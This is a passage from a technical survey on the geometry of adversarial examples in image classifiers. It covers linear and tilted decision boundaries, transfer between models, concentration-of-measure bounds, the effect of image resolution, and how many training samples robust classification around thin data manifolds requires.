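and chooses the class by the sign of f. At the two data points, f is +1 and −1 whatever the value of s, so accuracy is perfect.

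To carry the first point to the boundary, a perturbation has to lower f by 1. The most effective perturbation of L2 length r lowers f by r times the length of the weight vector, which is √(1 + (D − 1)s²). The most effective perturbation of L-infinity size ε subtracts ε from every coordinate (for positive s) and lowers f by ε · (1 + (D − 1)s). The distances to the boundary are therefore

L2 distance = 1 / √(1 + (D − 1)s²),

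L-infinity distance = 1 / (1 + (D − 1)s).

For D = 3,072 and s = 0.2, the L2 distance is 1/√123.84, or about 0.09, and the L-infinity distance is 1/615.2, or about 0.0016. The other class is at a distance of 2. The shortest perturbation changes x₁ by 0.008 and each of the other coordinates by 0.0016, and over 99 percent of its squared length comes from movement perpendicular to the axis that separates the classes.

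| s | Tilt | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | L2 length at which random noise typically changes f by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 29° | 0.87 | 0.032 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 70° | 0.34 | 0.0065 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 85° | 0.09 | 0.0016 | 5 |

When s is 0.2, random noise of length 1 is 11 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, but it changes the label less than once in a million tries. The table also shows that linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, since the classifier with s = 0 is linear too. A large D is not enough either, because if s shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, the L2 distance stays almost the same as D grows.

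The example assumes the off-axis weights without explaining them. The loss on the two data points is the same for every s, so fitting the data does not favor 0.2 over 0. An explanation has to come from how training starts and proceeds.

### Random noise and transfer between models

All these accounts predict that random noise is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation. If errors lie in rare pockets, noise seldom hits one. If the boundary is flat, tilted or not, most of the noise runs parallel to it and brings the image no closer to crossing. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that for linear classifiers the noise has to be longer by a factor proportional to √D. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly, and to attackers limited to a random subspace of k dimensions. Such an attacker needs a perturbation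 about √(D/k) times as long as the shortest adversarial one. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with k as low as a hundredth of D, the measured lengths were on average within 10 percent of this prediction. The agreement suggests that boundaries near images are almost flat, but it cannot show whether they are tilted.

Adversarial images do not lie in pockets so tiny that a little noise moves them out. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. Restoring the correct labels completely took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had created the adversarial images. The labels of the original images were even more stable.

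Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and enlarged the adversarial perturbations to a root-mean-square size of 0.1. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 98 percent in a differently built network trained on the same half, and 43 percent in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of about 3 percent. Pockets do not explain transfer, since different networks should have them in different places.

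Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar weights, and so roughly the same linear function, which means a perturbation in the same direction fools them all. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3 percent.

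Tilting alone does not predict transfer. In the worked example, a second classifier could have off-axis weights of the same size but with random signs. It would be equally accurate and equally vulnerable, but the first classifier's shortest perturbation would lower the second's score only from 1 to about 0.99. Transfer requires models to tilt in similar directions, and the data in the example do not force them to.

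The boundaries of real models are similar. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared two MNIST networks along adversarial directions. The first network's boundary was 1.64 from an image on average, and the second network's boundary differed from it by only 0.32. In another pair, an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also found that the boundaries of different models align closely.

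Similar weights may not explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, however. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites a finding that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, though networks with different weights can still compute similar functions. Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which transfer fails. They altered two central pixels to have the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. A linear classifier cannot use this clue, but a quadratic one relied on it, and neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. Transfer therefore depends on which features the models share, and later researchers traced it to features that are predictive but fragile.

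*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents the linear account's first-order calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. But one gradient step is already the best attack on a truly linear classifier, and Salvatore and colleagues object that it is difficult to explain with this account why repeated steps work better on networks. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty that helps prevent failures in adversarial training by making the loss more linear around each training image, which would be odd if too much linearity caused the vulnerability.

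Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, saw no consensus on why small perturbations fool classifiers, and neither did Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the earlier explanations all assume some flaw in the model or its training. They proposed instead that in high dimensions, almost every image could be close to a misclassified one even when the error rate is very low.

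## Whether high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues tested their idea on a problem with an exact solution. The data are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Perfect accuracy is possible because the two spheres' points lie at different distances from the centre.

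Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so its correct class cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In spaces of 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors after enough training.

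These errors lie on the data manifold. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so the intrinsic dimension is high and the dimension gap is only 1. Natural images have a low intrinsic dimension and a gap of thousands. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial examples don't require a large gap, but it doesn't show what causes them in photographs.

A simpler network makes it possible to see how such accurate classifiers go wrong. It squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀, the boundary is

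α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. The ellipsoid cuts through the inner sphere near any axis whose coefficient is above 1, and sticks out through the outer sphere near any axis whose coefficient is below 0.59. The network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on 1 million, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, but Gilmer and colleagues calculated from them an error rate of only about 10⁻²⁰.

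Wrong coefficients rarely cause errors on random points because such points are almost never near an axis. On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1 and are each about 1/500 on average, so the weighted sum is close to the average coefficient. If half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, all of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8. The sum for a random point has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the boundary value of 1 is more than ten standard deviations away. An attacker can still cause an error by moving the point a distance of about 0.36 towards the coordinates with coefficient 1.1.

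Further training doesn't necessarily repair such a network. Gilmer and colleagues initialized one with perfect coefficients, and after 1,000 training steps they could find adversarial examples again. The average loss kept falling because training made the network more confident about typical points, but the loss at the worst points rose.

### Why a few errors are close to almost every point

The spheres also allow a theorem that holds for every classifier. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed number is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 percent of the time. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the mean distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

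Φ⁻¹(p) / √D.

The proof uses the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from other points. An older isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings, shows that this arrangement is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1 percent of the surface extends 11 degrees from the pole, and the average point is nearly 80 degrees from the cap.

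In 500 dimensions the same cap extends almost to the equator. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere is close to the equator, whichever pole one picks. To contain 1 percent of the points, the cap has to start at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.10, which is also roughly its mean distance from a random point. Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold, to one in ten million, raises Φ⁻¹(p) to 5.2 and the distance to only 0.23.

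Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. Rearranging the errors would barely have increased that distance, so on the spheres these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

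On MNIST there is much more room for improvement. Gilmer and colleagues cut along a direction in which the digits vary strongly to construct a set that contains 1 percent of them. The mean L2 distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The error rate alone therefore doesn't force errors to be this close. Adversarial training supports this conclusion, since it makes image classifiers more robust without making them more accurate.

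### From the sphere to other spaces

The sphere is one example of a space with concentration of measure, where almost all points lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to all such spaces. They define α(b) as the largest share of the probability that can be farther than b from a set that holds at least half of it. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all points are within b of an error.

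To prove this, suppose that at least half of the points are farther than b from every error. By the definition of α(b), all but a share α(b) of the space is within b of these points. The errors occupy a share larger than α(b), so some error must be within b of one of these points, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the points are therefore within b of an error, and all but a share α(b′) of the space is within b + b′ of one.

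In many standard spaces, α(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · D), where k₁ and k₂ are constants and typical distances are about 1, so perturbations of order 1/√D are enough. This bound holds for the sphere, the uniform distribution over the cube and the normal distribution. It also holds for data with independent coordinates if distance is the number of coordinates changed, divided by D. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and a classifier had an error rate of 1 percent, then by the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use, changing about 170 values would be enough to reach an error from 99 percent of images. Pixel values in photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images form a concentrated space. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same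 kind of argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

These arguments start from an error and spread outwards, so they don't apply to a perfect classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start from the decision boundary instead. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube of possible images. Let U be the highest probability density of the class, measured so that a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. A random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 length ε, with a probability of at least

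1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version of the bound comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected a misprint in the exponent. The bound doesn't contain the ambient dimension D. With U = 1, a perturbation of L2 length 1 is enough to fool the classifier on at least 99.3 percent of images, whether they have a thousand values or a million. Spread evenly across an image, that perturbation changes each value by 4.6 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 steps for ImageNet. The bound is much weaker for L-infinity perturbations, and at a limit of 8/255 it is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

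The bound also depends heavily on U. Suppose a class is spread evenly but uses only half of the brightness range in each of 3,072 coordinates. Its share of the cube's volume is 2⁻³⁰⁷², so U is 2³⁰⁷². The bound then guarantees nothing until ε is about 26, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points of the cube. If the class lies exactly on a manifold of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that one can thicken the manifold by adding slight noise to every pixel, then apply the theorem. This makes U finite, but it is still enormous if the thickened manifold is thin.

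Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that dimension isn't the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the L2 length of the perturbations sufficient to fool any possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. A robust classifier for small digits also works for large ones if it first averages each block, and averaging shortens any perturbation to at most 1/b of its L2 length. The necessary change per pixel therefore stays the same. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool as the digits grew. For adversarially trained networks, the L2 length needed to fool them doubled when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and again from 56 to 112, in line with the theorem.

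They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same ambient dimension (3,136 and 3,072), but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads them more widely and lowers U. This is plausible, but they didn't measure U, and the two tasks also differ in how similar their classes are.

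### Bounds that depend on the intrinsic dimension

A bound for images on a manifold has to use distances along the manifold. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth function generates each image from d independent, normally distributed numbers. Suppose the function enlarges distances by a factor of at most L, and the classifier assigns at most half of the images to any one class. The share of images whose classification changes within L2 length η, without leaving the set of generated images, is then at least

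1 − 1.25 · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83 percent. Fawzi and colleagues judge whether 2L is short by rescaling the images so that their average length is about √d, the same as that of the lists of d numbers. If L is 1, the perturbation is 2 percent as long as an image for d = 10,000, 20 percent for d = 100 and 37 percent for d = 30. The bound doesn't depend on the ambient dimension. Neighbour-based methods give estimates of d near 30 for CIFAR-10, and at that value the bound would allow very robust classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth function with very many inputs can generate natural images.

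They also proved that allowing perturbations to leave the manifold need not make a classifier much more vulnerable. Any classifier can be modified to give each image the label of the nearest generated image. Suppose a perturbation turns a generated image x into x′, and the modified classifier labels the two differently. The generated image nearest to x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so its distance from x is at most twice the length of the perturbation. Any perturbation that fools the modified classifier is therefore at least half as long as the shortest one that fools the original classifier on the manifold.

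Real networks are much less robust than either result requires. For images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 100, the bound implies that a perturbation 10 percent as long as a typical image can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. An ordinary network failed on a quarter of them at 0.59 percent when the attack stayed within the generator's range, and at 0.02 percent when it did not. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 0.83 and 0.2 percent. Perturbations restricted to the generator's range therefore had to be about 30 times as long as unrestricted ones for the first network and 4 times as long for the second, although a ratio of 2 is possible in principle. Concentration limits robustness, but some other cause must explain why these networks fall so far below the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also offer a reason why adversarial examples transfer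 between classifiers. If two classifiers rarely disagree on generated images, most images have a perturbation that fools both, and the upper bound on its length is the same as for one classifier.

Intrinsic dimension has a similar effect on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign an image to the class of the most similar training image. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) proved that as the local intrinsic dimension around a test point rises, less noise is needed on average to make its k-th nearest neighbour its nearest one.

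The way distances to neighbours grow, which the dimension estimators also use, explains why. If the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, the hundredth neighbour is typically about 23 percent farther away than the nearest one for d = 25, and about 5 percent farther for d = 100. If an attack moves a point towards its hundredth neighbour, and the other neighbours lie roughly at right angles to that direction, the hundredth becomes the nearest once the point has moved about a fifth of the original nearest-neighbour distance for d = 25, and about a twentieth for d = 100.

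*High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), by largely the same group, extends the analysis to search engines, where an attacker may want to move an item up or down a ranking. Furon (2021), one of its contributors, gave a simpler proof. The relevant dimension is again d rather than D. But the theorem concerns the order of neighbours, and neighbouring photographs are usually much farther apart than an image and its adversarial example. A perturbation one fifth the distance to the nearest photograph can still be visible, so the result doesn't explain why a deep network fails after an invisible one.

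### Classes that occupy almost no volume

All the impossibility results assume that the data are well spread out, either over the image space or over the inputs of a generator. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of it lies in a set whose volume is at most C · exp(−Dε), for some constant C. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised to avoid confusion.

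Pal and colleagues proved that if some classifier is right about nearly all images under every perturbation of L2 length up to ε, at least one class must be localised. An image is safe from these perturbations only if it lies at least ε inside the classifier's region for its class. In high dimensions, trimming a layer of thickness ε from a region removes nearly all of its volume. For example, trimming 0.05 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.95³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁸, of its volume. Nearly all of the class therefore has to fit into the small volume that remains.

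Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that almost none of one class lies within 2ε of the small set that holds another. A robust classifier then exists, and it can give each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set.

They illustrate this with a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had also proved a bound. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen pole, with infinite density at the pole, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. Because of the infinite density, the bound no longer guarantees adversarial examples. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes. Points of the first class are spread evenly in their distance from the pole, so a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of them across the cut. Almost all of the second class is near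 the equator, far from the cut.

This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which apply to classes that are spread out, but it doesn't show that photographs allow robust classification. Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision, not from measurements of images, that natural images are probably localised. Any class on a manifold of lower dimension has zero volume and so is localised automatically. Whether photographs allow robust classifiers therefore depends mainly on how far apart the classes are. The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find a robust classifier if one exists.

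### The same photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in June 2026 and then tested whether dimension matters in practice. Earlier comparisons had used datasets with different content, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, or had artificially enlarged small images. The team started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 values per image. The images came from VegSeed, which has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, Food-30, which has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, and ResynthDB, which has 17,411 computer-generated pictures. The task for ResynthDB is to identify which of ten image generators produced each picture.

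To measure localisation, they put a box around all images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / D.

If λ is 0.80, the sides of the box have a geometric mean of e^(−0.80), or 0.45. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers used resolutions of only 32 to 96 pixels and made at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The average λ rose with resolution in every collection, from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

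Part of this rise is probably an artefact of having too few images. At 96 pixels, a class has about 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, so the narrowest sides of the box come out too short. If the images were independent, this error would add about 0.4 to λ, much less than the measured rise. But they are altered copies of a few hundred photographs, so the true error may be larger.

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is useless even for the class with the lowest λ, 0.66. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λD) has a maximum density U of at least e^(λD), so the bound can guarantee adversarial examples only if the mean squared error of the perturbation is greater than about λ/π, which is 0.21 for λ = 0.66. The mean squared difference between two random points of the cube is only 0.167 on average, and the attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared error between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

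However, the measurement is weak evidence about separation, because the box around an entire collection is also tiny, with a λ at 96 pixels of 2.31 for VegSeed, 1.86 for Food-30 and 2.46 for ResynthDB. Most of the localisation therefore comes from what all the images have in common. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the stronger condition generally intractable to test on real images, so they used attacks instead.

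They trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, using four designs: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder trained on captioned pictures. For each design they tried ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean up the input, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise. They attacked every network with a form of PGD that stops at the first error, and recorded the mean squared error (MSE) sufficient to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly.

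The MSE fell as resolution increased in nearly every comparison. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, over 20 on ResynthDB, and somewhere in between on VegSeed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that it fell more on ResynthDB because recognising a generator relies on weaker cues than recognising a dish.

They also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class. They proved that if every class region fills at least a fixed share V of the cube, the attacker needs an additional L2 length that depends on V but not on D, so its per-pixel size shrinks as D grows. For V = 1/1,000, the additional length is about 1.5. But the proof also assumes that U stays bounded, which their measurements contradict. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones,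 but they too became easier at higher resolution, and they succeeded for every combination of original and target class. The difference in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank in every collection, but one would expect that whenever both values fall. The ratio of the two values is more informative, and it also fell in most cases, though not always at the highest resolutions.

### L2 length or change per pixel

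The squared L2 length is the MSE times the number of values in the image, which rises by a factor of 39 when the image grows from 64 to 400 pixels per side. The L2 length therefore rises unless the MSE falls by at least that factor.

| Task and network | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | MSE, millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
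| | L2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| Food-30, MobileNet, ordinary training | MSE, millionths | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 |
| | L2 length | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, adversarial training | MSE, millionths | 34.6 | 14.2 | 6.48 | 1.49 |
| | L2 length | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet, adversarial training | MSE, millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 |
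| | L2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

On Food-30, the L2 length rises as resolution increases from 64 to 400 pixels, for every combination of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it rises for all the EfficientNet networks but falls for all the MobileNet and ResNet-50 networks except one, for which it hardly changes. Most of the photograph classifiers therefore become harder to fool at higher resolution when measured by L2 length, but easier when measured by MSE. One would expect a roughly constant L2 length from a theorem with a bounded U, but only some of the cases come close to this.

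MSE is the fairer measure for rescaled images because it stays the same when one enlarges an image together with its perturbation. When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, a perturbation must be 6.25 times as long to be equally visible. The perturbation needed to fool the ResNet-50 on Food-30 is only 2.65 times as long. Its size per value falls from 4.5 to 1.9 brightness steps, so the higher-resolution network is more vulnerable.

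High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier this vulnerable. Suppose one averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a 256-pixel photograph and passes the result to the network trained at 64 pixels. Averaging cuts the L2 length of a perturbation to a quarter or less and the number of pixels to a sixteenth, so it can't increase the MSE. Fooling this combination therefore takes at least the MSE that the 64-pixel network withstands, about 316 millionths, while the network trained at 256 pixels withstands only 86.5 millionths. A classifier with 196,608 inputs can evidently be more robust than the one that training produced, although the combination might be less accurate on unaltered photographs, because the networks in the study were usually more accurate at higher resolutions.

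Training may account for part of the difference. During adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is the L2 length of a step, as is usual for this type of attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2 at any resolution. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each colour value by 4.6 brightness levels in a 64 × 64 image but only 0.7 in a 400 × 400 image. The higher-resolution networks would then have been trained on much fainter perturbations. This can't explain the trend in networks with ordinary training, though.

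*First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) gives a cause that applies to both. It proves that, for many standard network designs before training, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components grows as √D. If those components are of similar size, the gradient's Euclidean length stays about constant. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to change the loss by a given amount then stays about constant too, and its MSE falls in proportion to 1/D. The MobileNet given ordinary training on Food-30 comes close to this pattern. In the paper's experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened it.

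The number of inputs to the network can't be the whole explanation either. The CLIP-based networks resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original resolution, and on Food-30 with ordinary training the MSE that fooled them still fell by a factor of 6.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the resolution effect comes from the geometry of the data rather than the design of the networks.

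## How much data it takes to be right in the space around a thin manifold

### The tube around each class

Theorems based on concentration of measure relate vulnerability to the ambient dimension D or the intrinsic dimension d. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) studied the difference D − d, which is the number of independent directions leading off the data manifold. They argued that a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong very close to it, and that such errors become easier to find as that number grows.

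In their model, each class has its own manifold, and the manifolds don't touch. An attacker can move any point on a class manifold by up to ε. The resulting points form a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and a robust classifier has to give the whole tube the label of its class. The tube has as many dimensions as the space around it. For example, a curve in a room has one dimension, but the solid tube around it has three. If photographs of cats lie on a 30-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, the tube around them has 3,072 dimensions, and all the training photographs lie along its core.

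The safest boundary stays as far as possible from every class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this boundary the decision axis. It consists of the points whose two nearest classes are equally far away. For two parallel sheets, it is the flat sheet halfway between them. The reach of the decision axis is its shortest distance from the data, which is half the smallest distance between two classes. (This is different from the reach of a single manifold.) If ε is below the reach of the decision axis, the tubes don't overlap, and the decision axis classifies all of them correctly. A robust classifier therefore exists, but learning one may take a lot of data.

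### Different boundaries for L2 and L-infinity

The decision axis depends on how distance is measured. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two concentric spheres. In L2 distance, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between them. In L-infinity distance, the points within a given distance of a centre form a cube. If a cube resting on the pole of the inner sphere is enlarged until its upper corners touch the outer sphere, its centre is equally far from both spheres and so lies on the L-infinity decision axis. In high dimensions, a cube's corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are, so the cube is still small when its corners touch the outer sphere. For radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the cube's centre is only 0.05 above the pole, while the L2 decision axis is 1 above it.

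Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust under both measures. They use this to explain why the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity perturbations kept only 35 percent accuracy under L2 attacks, a result other researchers had blamed on overfitting.

The spheres don't quite prove the conclusion. Their smallest L-infinity distance is 2/√3,072, so no boundary can guarantee robustness beyond half of that, or 0.018, and the halfway sphere achieves this too. A simpler example does prove it. Put one class at the point (0, 0) of a plane and the other at (2, 1). The point (1.1, 0.1) is at an L2 distance of 1.10 from the first class, which is less than half the L2 distance of 2.24 between the classes, so an L2-optimal boundary must give it the first class's label. Its L-infinity distance from the second class is 0.9, which is less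 than half the L-infinity distance of 2 between the classes, so an L-infinity-optimal boundary must give it the second class's label.

### Filling the tube with balls

Adversarial training teaches a network the correct label in a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much of the tube such balls can cover. For n training images on a manifold of d-dimensional volume V, the share is at most

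n · (ε^d / V) · π^(d/2) · Γ((D − d)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(m + 1) = m!. The proof adds up the volumes of the balls as if none overlapped. It then divides by a lower bound on the tube's volume, obtained by attaching a ball of radius ε in the D − d normal directions to every point of the manifold.

For a flat sheet of area 1, d is 2 and the ratio of the two Γ terms is 2/D. The balls can then fill the tube only if

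n ≥ D / (2πε²).

By contrast, 64 balls of radius 0.1 are enough to cover the sheet itself in any number of dimensions.

| D | Balls needed to fill the tube, at least (ε = 0.1) | Share of the tube that 64 balls can cover, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 100% |
| 784 | 12,500 | 0.5% |
| 3,072 | 48,900 | 0.13% |
| 150,528 | 2.4 million | 0.003% |

The balls cover so little because most points in a ball are offset from its center almost entirely in directions normal to the sheet. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius 0.1 is typically only 0.0026 from the center, measured along the sheet. For larger d, the number of balls needed grows roughly as D^(d/2), so with d = 30, quadrupling D multiplies that number by about a billion.

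However, the count depends on the balls having exactly the same radius as the tube. Most of the tube's volume is almost 0.1 from the sheet, out of reach of a ball of radius 0.1 centred slightly to one side. But 289 balls of radius 0.11, centred on a 17 by 17 grid, cover the same tube in any number of dimensions. A large gap therefore means that covering takes many balls only when the training perturbations are no larger than the attacker's.

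### Why nearest neighbours need fewer samples

When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, they used larger balls, with a radius R equal to the reach of the decision axis. In their model, adversarial training guarantees the correct label inside the ball around each training image, but the network may give any label outside these balls.

Suppose every point of a class manifold has a training image of its class within distance δ. A point in the tube is at most ε from its own manifold, so it is at most ε + δ from a training image of its class. It is also at least 2R − ε from every other class. The two methods are therefore certain to label it correctly if

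nearest neighbour: δ ≤ 2(R − ε),

balls: δ ≤ R − ε.

The nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates twice the distance, and halving δ takes about 2^d times as many images. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For two parallel flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out the exact requirements and proved that the balls need at least 2^(d/2) times as many training images as the nearest-neighbour classifier. This factor is 2 for d = 2 and 32,768 for d = 30, and it does not depend on the ambient dimension.

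The advantage comes from the shape of each training image's Voronoi cell, the region where that image determines the label. The cell contains all points closer to that image than to any other training image. When training images are dense along the manifold, their cells are narrow along it and long in the normal directions, which is the shape needed to cover a tube around the manifold.

Robustness can also require a larger network. Many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, which in a plane are line segments. Separating two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 takes at least three segments. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula gives a minimum of 8 segments for separating the tubes around them when ε = 0.9, and 23 when ε = 0.99. For spheres, the minimum number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension when ε is close enough to the reach.

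### Experiments with a growing gap

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built two artificial problems in which they could add dimensions to the surrounding space without changing the data. The first has 1,000 random training points on each of two concentric circles. As they added dimensions, small networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to fool. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the resulting adversarial examples correctly.

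They also measured how close the perturbations were to perpendicular to the circles. The last column of the table gives the calculated share for random directions.

| Dimension gap | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of a normal direction | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At small gaps, the perturbations are much closer to perpendicular than random directions are. At a gap of 500, they are slightly less perpendicular than random directions, so the measurement gives no evidence that the attack favors perpendicular directions there. The shortest path from one circle to the other is also perpendicular to both, so even attacks on a perfect classifier would produce nearly perpendicular perturbations.

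The second problem has two square sheets, 20 units a side and 2 apart. The training points are at the corners of a grid and the test points at the centres of its cells. Networks adversarially trained on perturbations of L2 length up to 1 were still vulnerable to shorter ones, and more so as the gap grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training points made no errors at any gap. Adversarially trained networks were less robust even with 6,498 points.

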